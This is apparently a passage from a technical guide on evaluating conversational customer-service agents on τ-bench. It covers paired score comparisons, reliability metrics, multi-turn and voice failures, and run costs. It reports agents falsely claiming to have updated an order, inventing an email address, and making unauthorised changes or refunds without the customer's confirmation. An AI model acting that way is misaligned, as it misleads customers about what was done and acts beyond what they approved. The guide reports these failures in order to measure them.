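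### Comparing agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should compare their scores on each task and average the differences. This cancels out difficulty that affects both agents.

For example, suppose agent A passes 40 of 50 tasks and agent B passes 35, with one trial per task. Treating the two scores as independent gives A a lead of 10 points, plus or minus 17. Now suppose both agents pass the same 33 tasks and fail the same 8, while A passes 7 that B fails and B passes 2 that A fails. The standard error of the mean difference across the 50 tasks is then 5.9 points, so the lead is 10 points, plus or minus 11.5. Comparing the agents task by task is much more precise and needs no extra trials, although the 10-point lead could still be chance. With several trials per task, each task's difference is between the two agents' average scores on that task.

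A leaderboard contains many such comparisons. Ten equally good agents form 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about two would show a "significant" difference by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's paired method to any number of models. After applying it to six models and 1,497 shared questions, Mandujano Reyes concludes that claims about ranking need both the pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

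Pairing requires results for each task, which most leaderboards don't provide. AIMS's *tau2-bench* page, from a Stanford laboratory, does provide them for 31 test subjects on the τ²-bench domains, including the telecom variants.

### What to hold fixed and report

In a comparison, everything except the agent should stay the same. Someone who reads a single score needs to know at least the following:

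- **Task and grader version.** GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort scored 51.6% on Princeton's page for the original 50 airline tasks and 67.7% on the 26 clean ones. Smaller updates also have an effect. When Artificial Analysis adopted a new version of the banking tasks and new grader models in August 2026, scores in its index rose slightly.
- **User model and its prompt.** OpenRouter always uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the customer because another model would shift the scores.
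- **The agent's prompt and scaffold.** A scaffold is the program that passes messages and tool results to the model. Princeton HAL lists o4-mini at high reasoning effort twice, at 56% and at 18%, evidently with different scaffolds. In telecom, Barres and colleagues found that rewriting the policy as a step-by-step workflow slightly improved the agents' results.
- **Step limit.** Yao and colleagues stopped each trial after 30 agent actions. OpenRouter allows 200 steps and gives a score of 0 to any trial that reaches the limit. In one, GPT-4o mini sent the same rejected booking dozens of times until the limit ended the trial. A limit of 30 would make the longest banking task, with its 33 tool calls, impossible.
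- **Reasoning effort and temperature.** On Princeton HAL's page, the best result for o4-mini was 36% at low effort and 56% at high effort, each from a single run.
- **Provider and date.** OpenRouter finds that the same model can score differently depending on which company runs it.
- **Trials.** The report should give the number per task, the rule for discarding them and the method behind the interval.

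A usable result might read "Airline tasks from τ³-bench, 50 tasks with 4 trials each, pass^1 80% (95% interval 71% to 89%, calculated by task), pass^4 64%", followed by the models and settings.

### Princeton's wider measures of reliability

pass^k covers only whether the outcome repeats. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed a broader definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They tested 15 models on the 26 clean airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks without a customer. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* page has airline results for 13 agents, with 1 as the best possible score:

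| Dimension | How the evaluator measures it | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times and compare the outcomes, the actions and the resources used | 0.62–0.82 |
| Predictability | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is, and compare the answer with the outcome | 0.41–0.87 |
| Robustness | Inject tool faults, change data formats or reword the request, then divide the success rate by the normal one | 0.85–0.99 |
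| Safety | Have a model judge look for breaches of four rules and rate how serious they are | 0.81–1.00 |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions.

Outcome consistency should be read alongside accuracy. The most accurate agent passed 83.1% of its trials and had the highest consistency (0.77). The least accurate agent passed only 32.1% but had the second-highest consistency (0.69), because an agent that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent. An agent that passed 78.5% scored just 0.50 for consistency.

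The outcome consistency scale is also uneven. With five trials, a task contributes 1 if all trials end the same way, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ. An agent that passes or fails at random would average 0.2 with five trials and approach 0 with more, so scores from different numbers of trials are not comparable.

The other parts of consistency compare the actions an agent took across repeated trials. All 13 agents were better at repeating the same kinds of action (0.82 to 0.89) than at repeating them in the same order (0.70 to 0.79). These differences may be harmless in a customer conversation, but they make it harder to check afterwards that an agent followed procedure.

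A business should be able to use predictability to decide when to have a person check the agent's work. The summary measure is the Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). This score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a score equal to its success rate. Several of the weaker agents had scores close to their success rates, including one that passed 50.0% of its trials and had a predictability of 0.51.

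A better guide is the share of pairs, each with one success and one failure, in which the agent was more confident in the success. Guessing would score 0.5. The best agent scored 0.75, but five of the 13 scored below 0.5, so those five agents' confidence was no help in choosing which cases to check.

Most agents handled tool faults and changed formats well. Rewording the request caused bigger differences, with scores from 0.74 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues found this surprising, since a failed tool seems more serious than a reworded request.

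The four safety rules cover unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, identity checks and attempts to get around the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach. The agent with the highest accuracy broke a rule in about 2% of trials, and the worst agent in about 33%. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare but severe failures. Their safety score has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it is 1 minus the product of the breach rate and the average severity. An agent that does the worst possible thing in 2% of trials still scores 0.98.

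One study found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The τ-bench evidence is thin because it covers only 26 tasks and one scaffold. Faulty tasks also distort the results. On the original 50 tasks, GPT-5.2's predictability was 0.65 instead of 0.78, because a wrong answer key makes a confident and correct agent look overconfident.

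### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

No single series of scores runs from the first τ-bench to the present, because the tasks, the simulated users and the testers have all changed. Only scores within a row of this table come from the same test:

| Test | Simulated user | Agent | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, 2024 (Yao and colleagues) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 35.2% | 61.2% | – |
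| τ²-bench, June 2025 (Barres and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 56% | 74% | 34% |
| Original airline tasks, 2025 (Princeton HAL) | not listed | o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | – | – |
| 26 clean airline tasks, 2026 (Princeton) | not listed | best of 13 agents | 83.1% | – | – |
| τ²-bench airline, November 2026 (OpenRouter) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.1 | 80.0% | – | – |
| τ²-bench telecom, late 2026 (Artificial Analysis) | Qwen3-235B | JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 | – | – | 99.1% |

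(GPT-4o's 35.2% comes from the main comparison. The 33.2% in the experiment without a policy was a separate measurement.)

Telecom scores changed the most. In mid-2025 telecom was the hardest domain, and GPT-4.1 passed a third of the trials. On Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* page, the top two models now score 99.1% and GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model, scores 98.8%, a difference of about a third of one task. Repeated trials can't separate these models much either, because an agent with a true success rate of 99.1% has a pass^8 of at least 93%. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced telecom in its index with the banking tasks to "better separate frontier models".

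The airline domain is a less obvious case. On OpenRouter's page, 39 of the 141 entries are within five points of the lead, and the standard deviations between runs are mostly one to three points. With 50 tasks, an evaluator couldn't reliably rank those 39. OpenRouter argues that the domain still has headroom because the top models fail one task in five, but the leader, GPT-5.1, was a year old at the time of the run. If much newer models don't score higher, some of the remaining failures probably come from the tasks, the grader or the simulated user. OpenRouter uses the test to compare providers, not to measure how capable models are.

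Unlike in telecom, pass^k could still show differences among these airline agents, because an agent with an 80% success rate can have a pass^8 anywhere from 17% to 80%. The evaluator would first have to remove the faulty tasks and the user errors.

There are fewer recent results for the shop tasks. By 2026, Sierra reported that leading models routinely exceeded 80% in the airline, shop and telecom domains, and *GRADUS* reported a score of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the shop. The shop has 115 tasks, so a score near 89% from a single run has a margin of error of about six points, which is too wide to separate models that all score in the high eighties. AIMS marks τ²-bench as a whole as saturated, meaning that its scores are too close to the maximum to be informative.

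Agents still have plenty of room to improve on the banking tasks, where the top score is 51.3%, and in spoken conversations. In its March 2026 τ³-bench announcement, Sierra reported success rates of 26% to 38% for voice agents with background noise and interruptions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before answering. The voice agents reached 31% to 51% with clean audio, so noise and interruptions explain only part of that gap.

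The newest models are harder to place on these scales because testers have moved to other benchmarks. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* no longer includes any τ-bench test. The airline, shop and telecom tests are still useful for catching a broken agent or a bad provider, but a business choosing between two leading models will learn little from high scores on them.

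## Failures that appear only in conversation

An agent that fails a τ-bench task might have failed even with a complete written brief, because it misread the policy or picked the wrong tool. The most direct way to find out is to run the same tasks with and without the simulated customer.

### Taking the customer out

Barres and colleagues compared the standard telecom test with two variants. In the no-user setting, a written ticket replaces the customer, and the agent controls every tool, including those on the phone. In the supplied-plan setting, the agent works with the customer again but also receives the full list of tool calls that solve the task, both its own and the customer's.

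Suppose John Smith's phone is in airplane mode and has a loose SIM card. Without a customer, the agent reads the phone's status itself and fixes both problems with two tool calls. When it is given the plan, the agent knows both repairs from the start but still has to get John to carry them out.

Removing the customer raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 34% to about 52% and o4-mini's from 42% to about 67%. Both gains exceed the most that chance could explain with four trials per task, which is about 13 points on the most cautious calculation.

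The gap between the no-user and standard settings estimates how much working through a customer lowers an agent's performance, and the gap between the supplied-plan and standard settings estimates how much having to find the solution lowers it. The plan helped both models, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. But the two effects overlap, because finding a fault through a customer takes both reasoning and conversation. With the plan, John's agent can skip the reasoning and most of the questions, so an evaluator can't add the two gaps together or divide the failures neatly between them.

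Apart from the better brief in the no-user setting, three other things affect the comparison:

- Without a customer, the agent has 30 more tools to choose from, which may make the task harder.
- The simulated user made critical errors in 6% of the telecom conversations that people checked, so up to about six points of the gap may be its fault.
- A different mix of easy and hard personas would give a different gap.

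Giving the agent the same ticket in both settings would remove the advantage of the better brief. The tasks also vary in how much cooperation they need. *Global Coherence* (2026), a study of systems in which several parties act on shared information, found that the solutions to 71 of the 114 tasks include actions by both the agent and the customer.

The workflow version of the policy helped agents slightly in the standard and no-user settings but lowered success when they also had the plan. Barres and colleagues suspect that having two sets of instructions confused the agents.

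The gap between success rates with and without a customer shrinks as tasks get longer. It was 30 to 40 points for tasks with few actions and under 20 points for tasks with many. On the longest tasks, both models' success rates with a customer were close to zero, so the gap could be no larger than the success rate without one, which also fell as tasks got longer. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that conversation gets easier in long tasks.

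Repeating this comparison with the best models of 2026 would show little gain from removing the customer. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page, which collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% with the customer present, so the gain could be at most 0.7 points. The tasks have been public since June 2025, so some of the improvement in scores may come from exposure to them.

Failures return when the situation changes during the call. *Global Coherence* altered telecom tasks so that a fact changed after the agent had read it, a permitted action became forbidden, or the company's system undid a completed change. GPT-6 Sol played both the agent and the customer. On seven altered tasks, the agent made the error being tested in 14 of the 34 conversations where it could have. When a program checked three policy conditions against the current records before every write, the error disappeared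 and the average reward rose from 0.63 to 0.86. The sample is small. A single-turn test can easily miss this problem because no time passes between reading a record and acting on it.

### What went wrong in the transcripts

The no-user comparison gives the size of the problem but doesn't identify the mistakes. Yao and colleagues sorted the 36 shop trials that GPT-4o failed through its own fault:

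| Kind of failure | Trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument in a tool call, or wrong information to the customer | 20 | The customer wants a less bright lamp, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent picks the wrong one |
| Wrong decision | 9 | The customer wants to exchange "a couple of items", and the agent exchanges one before collecting the other |
| Request only partly resolved | 7 | The customer wants a wrong address corrected in all orders, and the agent stops after checking one |

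In the lamp trial, the agent had all the information it needed but failed to find the one product that matched the request. The simulated customer then approved the wrong lamp without checking its features. Asking for confirmation prevents a mistake only if the customer notices it.

In the trial with two items, the order could be exchanged only once, so the policy required the agent to collect all the items first. The customer didn't know this and agreed to exchange the first item alone, which made the second exchange impossible. If the customer had named both items in one message, the agent would probably have put both into the same tool call.

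Wrong information can do damage later in the conversation. A customer who hears a wrong price may cancel an order she would otherwise have kept. Even if every later tool call does exactly what she asks, the final database will be wrong.

Success also fell as tasks required more writes to the database. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that agents need to remember better and work more systematically, and some agents did forget requests that the customer had made at the start. But success would fall even if agents forgot nothing. An agent that handles each request correctly 90% of the time will complete a task with four requests only 66% of the time. Running each request as its own task would show whether combining them causes additional failures.

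### The few actions that decide a trial

Cuadron and colleagues looked for the point where a successful trial turns into a failure. They call the first difference from a successful reference trial a decisive deviation if the altered trial then fails. They hypothesized that decisive deviations occur mainly in actions that change records, which made up only 14% to 18% of all steps.

To test this, they counted how many more or fewer writes each trial contained than the reference, and did the same for all other actions. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each unit of difference changes the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

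| Agent | Domain | Odds ratio per extra or missing write | Odds ratio per extra or missing other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Shop | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Shop | 0.08 | 0.91 |

Suppose GPT-5 has an 80% chance of success on an airline task, or odds of 4 to 1. One extra or missing write multiplies the odds by 0.13, which lowers the chance to about 34%. One extra look-up lowers it only to 79%.

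The effect is large, but much of it follows from how the grader works. The grader compares databases, so a missing write usually causes a failure by definition, while an extra look-up can't change the database. The regression also uses only the number of actions, not their content, so an agent that books the wrong flight with the right number of writes gets a distance of zero. It also covers the original tasks, where many answer keys were wrong, so some of the deviations may have been correct behaviour.

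Their experiment with two safeguards is stronger evidence. In one, a second model described each planned write in plain language and asked the customer to confirm it. The other gave the agent a short reminder of the rules before each write. Qwen3-Thinking's success rate on the corrected airline tasks rose from 58.0% to 68.7% with the confirmation step, 68.0% with the reminder and 78.7% with both. All three versions also trimmed the conversation history. On the shop tasks, either safeguard alone raised success from 66.9% to over 80%, but using both raised it only to 77.7%.

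The shop's policy already required the agent to get the customer's confirmation, so the gain suggests that Qwen3-Thinking often skipped this step or worded the question so that the customer couldn't spot the mistake. Stronger agents gained less. On the corrected airline tasks, the full safeguard added three points for GPT-5 and eight for Claude Sonnet 4, and in the shop Claude Sonnet 4 lost about one point.

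This work helps evaluators decide what to read first in a failed transcript. The database writes are few and easy to find, so comparing each one with the answer key and then reading back to the message that led to it is much quicker than reading from the beginning.

### When requirements arrive over several turns

Part of the difficulty of conversation arises as soon as someone splits a request over several messages, regardless of the customer's personality or whether the agent uses tools.

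For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 existing single-turn tasks into pieces. One task is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the conversation version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate he makes them, the target and the rate they melt in separate messages.

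Fifteen models lost an average of 39% of their original scores when they received the information in pieces over several messages. When they received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original scores, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In the function-calling tasks, which are the closest to τ-bench, GPT-4.1's score fell from 94.7% to 62.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 95.4% to 33.3%.

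Conversation mainly made the models less reliable. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times and compared each model's 90th-percentile score with its 10th-percentile score. In conversation, the 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't solve the problem. An agent with this pattern will score much higher on pass@k than on pass^k.

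The transcripts suggest that the model fails because it answers before it has all the information and fills the gaps with assumptions. When the user provides the missing facts, it patches its earlier answer instead of starting again. It also gives less weight to the middle of the conversation than to the first and last messages.

Listing all the information again in a final message helped only partly. It raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the model averaged 90.9% when the same list was the only message it received. The earlier turns therefore lowered its average by about 14 points.

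*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes some of the lost performance to the simulated user, who is passive and never objects when the model makes a wrong assumption, whereas a real person might say "no, that's not what I meant". Rewriting the user's messages to express the intention more clearly recovered much of the loss. Laban and colleagues, by contrast, think real losses are probably larger than those in their simulation, where every user eventually provides all the information and never wanders off the subject. Which of these biases is stronger will depend on the customers and, in a τ-bench-style test, on whether the scenario gives the simulated user a reason to object.

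Newer models still have this weakness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and three older or smaller models. At least 977 of 2,989 comparisons showed a clear loss when the information came in pieces, and the models that did best on complete requests weren't the most robust in conversation.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the model's own earlier messages were responsible. They kept the user's messages unchanged, replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On average this improved the score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in 237 conversations chosen because the model had done badly, replacing a single reply improved the result in 64%. That figure overstates the effect, because they tried every reply in turn and counted a conversation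 if any replacement helped, and some conversations would have improved by chance on a second run. In a subset with one small model, editing a reply still helped more than running the conversation again.

The same weakness affects agents that must search for their rules, as in the banking tasks. According to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), searching documents improves answers but doesn't remove the loss. The search also returns different documents when a question arrives in pieces than when it is asked all at once.

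*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found a similar drop with follow-up questions from real patients. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on later ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of conversation than the experiments that keep the task constant.

### Five faults to look for

These mechanisms lead to a handful of recognisable faults in customer-service transcripts:

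- The agent acts before asking. It cancels a flight without finding out the customer's reason, which the airline's policy requires.
- The agent doesn't get confirmation, as when Kimi-K2-Thinking moved a customer's refund to his gift card.
- The agent drops a second request. It completes a return, asks whether there is anything else, and the customer says no because she assumes that it has also corrected her address.
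- The agent gives instructions that the customer can't follow. It tells John Smith to turn off airplane mode, reseat the SIM card and restart the phone, all in one message. He will do only one of these at a time, and a real customer may not know where the SIM card is.
- The agent believes an unverified report. John says that airplane mode is off, but the phone is still in it. An agent that takes his word will look for faults elsewhere, while one that asks him to read out the status bar will find the problem immediately.

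The simulated user can also cause the last two faults, so the evaluator should first check whether it followed its scenario. Only a check of the agent's conduct will find the faults that leave the final database correct.

### Voice agents

Spoken conversations can also fail because of mishearing or timing. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) converted 278 airline, shop and telecom tasks into simulated phone calls. The agents are audio-native models, which take in and produce speech without a separate transcription step.

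GPT-4.1 writes the simulated caller's next line, and a speech program reads it aloud in one of seven voices. The software then adds background noise and reduces the sound to telephone quality. It divides the call into 200-millisecond steps, and both sides can speak in each step. Every two seconds, a model decides whether the caller should interrupt or murmur "mm-hmm". The call doesn't have to run in real time, so the caller's model can take as long as it needs.

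In clean calls, the caller has an American accent, doesn't interrupt and has no noise in the background. Realistic calls add noise, other accents and natural turn-taking. Over all three domains, xAI's agent fell from 51% in clean calls to 38% in realistic ones, OpenAI's from 49% to 35% and Google's from 31% to 26%. Ray and colleagues also added each difficulty separately in the shop:

| Voice agent | Clean | Noise only | Accents only | Turn-taking only | All three |
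|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 67% | 60% | 57% | 45% |
| xAI | 48% | 46% | 30% | 52% | 39% |
| Google | 45% | 40% | 44% | 33% | 30% |

Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and that of Google's by only one. With 114 tasks, chance could account for the drops from noise and xAI's small gain with turn-taking. In a second run of the shop tasks, all three agents again did worse in realistic calls. A speech program produced the accents, so the figures are a rough guide to how the agents would perform with real speakers.

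Even in clean calls, the best voice agent scored 34 points below GPT-5, a text model that reasons before answering. Much of this gap may have come from the voice agent's lack of such reasoning rather than from speech, because GPT-4.1, a text model that also lacks it, scored 54%, only three points above the best voice agent. A direct test would put a speech recogniser in front of the same text model, which Ray and colleagues leave for later.

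Ray and colleagues had two people label the first critical error in 91 failed calls. The calls came from tasks that text models passed but most voice agents failed in clean calls, and from tasks that most voice agents passed in clean calls but failed in realistic ones.

| First critical error | Failed in clean calls (43) | Failed in realistic calls (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning or procedure | 13 | 16 |
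| Agent misheard the caller | 10 | 16 |
| Agent invented facts or actions | 6 | 6 |
| Agent went silent or ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated caller | 9 | 5 |

They name authentication as the main bottleneck in both groups, although they don't count it separately. It comes at the start of the call, and the agent can't do anything else until it has identified the caller. Names and email addresses are also hard to guess from context. An agent that hears each character correctly 98% of the time will get a 20-character address completely right in only two calls out of three. The agents had instructions to ask for spelling letter by letter, but they still got names and addresses wrong.

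One printed call contains several of these errors in three minutes. Mei Patel wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle for the easiest one with the fewest pieces, and to correct her address in her profile and on all her orders. Google's agent first looks up an email address it made up. Once it has identified her, it asks for the puzzle's item ID, which she doesn't know. It finds the puzzle and offers a smaller one. She says "Yes, please", the agent stays silent for five seconds, and she moves on to the address. The agent corrects her profile, then says that it has also updated an order, but it never called the tool for that. She thanks it and ends the call. The agent made only one of the four required changes and never exchanged the puzzle.

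The silence is probably why Mei Patel ended up without her puzzle, and it has no equivalent in a text-based test. None of the three agents handled timing well. Google's left 19% of the caller's turns unanswered in realistic calls. OpenAI's answered all of them but also reacted to almost every cough, murmur and remark meant for someone else. xAI's interrupted the caller in the equivalent of 84% of turns. *DuplexWorld* cites a similar result from another test, EVA-Bench, in which no system was good at both completing tasks and holding a conversation.

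Sierra's *𝜏-voice* announcement reports that the best score for a voice agent rose from 30% for an OpenAI model of August 2025 to 67% for an xAI model of April 2026. The latest gain, 29 points in about two months, came from a voice model that reasons before it speaks. This supports the view that missing reasoning caused much of the earlier gap.

The 67% needs some caution because the same xAI model scored 52.1% when Artificial Analysis ran the same 278 tasks, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*. Sierra keeps its official caller voices private, and outside testers generate their own, which may explain part of the difference. The paper also says that a language model checks what the voice agent told the caller, whereas the text grader looks for exact strings, although Sierra describes the two graders as identical. Using a language model should make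 the voice grader more lenient about wording, so it wouldn't explain why voice scores are lower.

### Which failures need a customer who reacts

Many of the failures in this section would also appear in a single-turn test with a complete request, or in a replay test, which gives the agent a fixed series of customer messages and checks what it does next. A simulated customer is essential only when the outcome depends on how the customer responds to what the agent just said.

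| Failure | Simplest test that would catch it | What that test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong lamp or miscalculating a total | Single turn | Whether the customer notices |
| Breaking a rule when all the facts are known | Single turn | Whether the agent gives in when the customer argues |
| Losing a requirement given several turns earlier | Replay of fixed messages | Whether the customer corrects the agent |
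| Acting before asking or confirming | Replay that stops just before the write | What the agent does after an unexpected answer |
| Believing a false report | Replay with the false report included | Whether the agent discovers the error later |
| Forgetting a second request | Replay of fixed messages | Whether the customer reminds the agent |
| Mishearing a name | Recorded speech | Whether the agent recovers after a failed login |
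| Giving instructions that the customer can't follow | Customer who reacts | – |
| Changing the customer's mind with wrong information | Customer who reacts | – |
| Falling silent or talking over the caller | Caller who reacts in live audio | – |

The telecom comparison gives a rough estimate of how many failures require a conversation. GPT-4.1 failed 66% of trials with a customer and 48% without one. If all the failures without a customer would also have occurred with one, about 73% of its failures with a customer didn't require a conversation. For o4-mini the share is about 57%. These figures come from two 2025 models and from phone repairs, where the customer does much of the work. They don't separate failures that a replay would catch from those that appear only with a live customer.

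Single-turn tests can help find faults in one agent, but they are a poor way to choose between agents. In *SCB* (2026), a test of spoken reasoning, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.0% and GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% when they received the original question in a single turn. When the information was spread over several turns, the ranking reversed, as the Gemini model fell to 55.0% and GPT-4o Realtime rose to 76.6%.

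Replay has the same mismatch problem as any test on recorded dialogues, and Li and colleagues say that their replays leave out any later adaptation by the user. A replay is most trustworthy when it checks only the next action, such as whether the agent asks for a missing payment method before making an exchange.

A simulated customer can also follow a partial script. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), which tests voice agents on requests that change while the agent is working, schedules the customer's interventions in advance but lets the customer answer questions freely. In the 69 conversations where the agent asked for clarification, the customer answered all 92 questions. The schedule broke down in one conversation, where the agent kept asking about the same parameter until time ran out. This design suits evaluators who want every agent to face the same change of mind at the same stage of the task,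 which neither a fixed recording nor a freely improvising customer can guarantee.

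## What a run costs in money and time

The model fees for a run are

$$C = N \times K \times V \times (c_{\text{agent}} + c_{\text{user}} + c_{\text{grader}}),$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $K$ the number of trials per task, $V$ the number of agent versions compared, and each $c$ an average cost per conversation. Labour comes on top. People have to write and audit the tasks once, and read transcripts after every run.

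Suppose two versions of an agent each attempt 50 tasks four times, at $0.50 per conversation. The 400 conversations cost $200 in model fees. Reading a fifth of the transcripts, at six minutes each and $60 an hour, costs $480. Writing and auditing the tasks, at three hours per task and the same hourly rate, would have cost $9,000. These figures are assumed, but at current prices the model fees will often be the smallest of the three costs.

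Generating tasks by program is cheaper, but rejected proposals raise the cost. *EnactToM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reason about what others know, has a model propose tasks at $0.74 each. Its filters keep only about one proposal in 13, so each accepted task costs $9.70 and takes one to two hours.

### Why conversations are expensive

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. A model keeps nothing between calls, so each call has to contain the policy, the tool definitions and the whole conversation so far. If the policy and tool definitions take up $P$ tokens and each call adds $m$ tokens to the history, then $T$ calls need

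$$TP + m\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

input tokens. With $P = 5{,}000$, $m = 300$ and $T = 20$, that is 157,000 tokens, although the policy and the finished conversation together are only 11,000 tokens long. Twice as many calls would need 434,000 tokens, or 2.8 times as many.

In the original τ-bench, input made up 95.9% of the agent's cost, which Yao and colleagues attributed mainly to the long policy and tool definitions. The simulated user also takes in much more text than it produces, though on a smaller scale. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the customer in Jain and Sandhu's experiments, it read an average of 57,888 tokens per conversation and wrote 665.

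Models that reason before answering also produce a lot of output. One airline run with GPT-5 nano might use 60.5 million tokens, or 1.2 million per task, according to *Tau2*, the version in Inspect Evals, the UK government's collection of ready-made tests. Input accounts for 57.9 million of those tokens, but the provider had already stored 86% of that input from earlier calls and could charge less for that part. Of the 2.65 million output tokens, 85% were reasoning that the customer never saw.

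### Published costs since 2024

Yao and colleagues paid $0.38 per shop task for the agent (GPT-4o) and $0.23 for the simulated user (GPT-4). At $0.61 per conversation, one trial of all 115 tasks costs about $70, but the paper gives the cost as "around 200 dollars". That figure may cover three trials, which would cost $210, since the main experiments used at least three. Checking the tasks cost more than testing an agent on them, because it took more than 40 trials of every shop task, which would come to at least $2,800 at the same rate.

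A year later, Barres and colleagues paid $0.086 per task for the agent and $0.059 for the simulated user, with GPT-4.1 in both roles. One trial of the 279 airline, shop and telecom tasks cost about $40, and the four trials they ran would cost about $160. The simulated user accounted for roughly 40% of the fees in both studies.

The choice of agent affects the cost far more than anything else in the formula. On Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Retail* page, one run of the shop tasks cost $6.80 with GPT-4o mini and $1,135.22 with GPT-4.5 preview. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $45.89 and scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5 preview. The scaffold also affects the cost. In Princeton HAL's airline results, the two entries for o4-mini at high effort cost $11.36 and $20.57, and the cheaper one scored far higher. The airline costs don't include discounts for cached input, so a tester who uses caching would pay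 less.

Prices for current agents vary even more. OpenRouter's airline results from November 2026 include these:

| Agent | Success rate | Cost per conversation | Time per conversation | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.0% | $0.39 | 6.2 min | 34,200 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 79.5% | $0.22 | 11.8 min | 33,600 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 77.9% | $0.015 | 6.3 min | 21,700 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 75.8% | $0.009 | 1.9 min | 5,540 |

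A single trial of the 50 tasks would therefore cost $19.50 with GPT-5.1 and 45 cents with GLM 5.3 Flash. The most expensive of the 141 entries cost $2.91 per conversation, over 300 times as much as GLM 5.3 Flash, but scored lower, at 72.7%. OpenRouter doesn't state whether these averages include the simulated customer. *DecisionBench* (2026), which ran 11 models on airline and shop tasks, reports an average of $0.15 per task.

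In Jain and Sandhu's study, the cost of simulating the user ranged from $0.0063 per conversation with GPT-4.1 mini to $0.1841 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

τ-bench is inexpensive for an agent test. Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of $0.44 per τ-bench airline task on Princeton's leaderboards, compared with $3.26 per software repair in SWE-bench Verified. The long command-line tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) took 94 minutes and cost $48.40 each, on average. A full run of that benchmark with GPT-6 Astra cost about $30,581.

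### How long a run takes

The customer can't reply until the agent has written its message, and the agent often can't write until a tool has returned a result, so the steps in a conversation happen one after another. Running many conversations at once shortens the whole run but doesn't make any single conversation faster.

GPT-5.1 averaged 6.2 minutes per conversation, so four trials of 50 tasks would take almost 21 hours if run one at a time. With 32 conversations in parallel, they would take about 40 minutes, if the provider allowed that many requests. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) used up to 32 parallel workers for its web tasks and found that waiting for model responses took up most of the time.

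With enough workers, the run lasts as long as its slowest conversation. Average times on OpenRouter's airline page range from 21 seconds to 40.6 minutes, and an agent stuck in a loop can take much longer than its average. Token count is a poor guide to speed. Qwen3.5 generated slightly fewer tokens than GPT-5.1 but took almost twice as long. OpenRouter's *Benchmarks* overview lists GLM 5.3 as the fastest airline agent, at 42 seconds.

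### A single-turn suite of the same size

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, a million tokens cost $10 as new input, $12.50 as input that the provider also stores, $1 as stored input read again, and $50 as output. The table uses these prices to compare the 20-call conversation described above, with 150 output tokens per call, to a test that consists only of that conversation's first call. It leaves out the cost of the simulated user and any long reasoning.

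| 50 tests, one trial each | Without stored input | With stored input |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | $2.88 | $0.68 |
| Conversation | $86.00 | $18.69 |

The conversations cost about 30 times as much either way, and the gap can be wider in practice. DecisionBench's averages for four models range from about 4,700 to 9,600 tokens per call. At those rates, 50 single calls would use less than half a million tokens, compared with 60.5 million in Inspect Evals' example.

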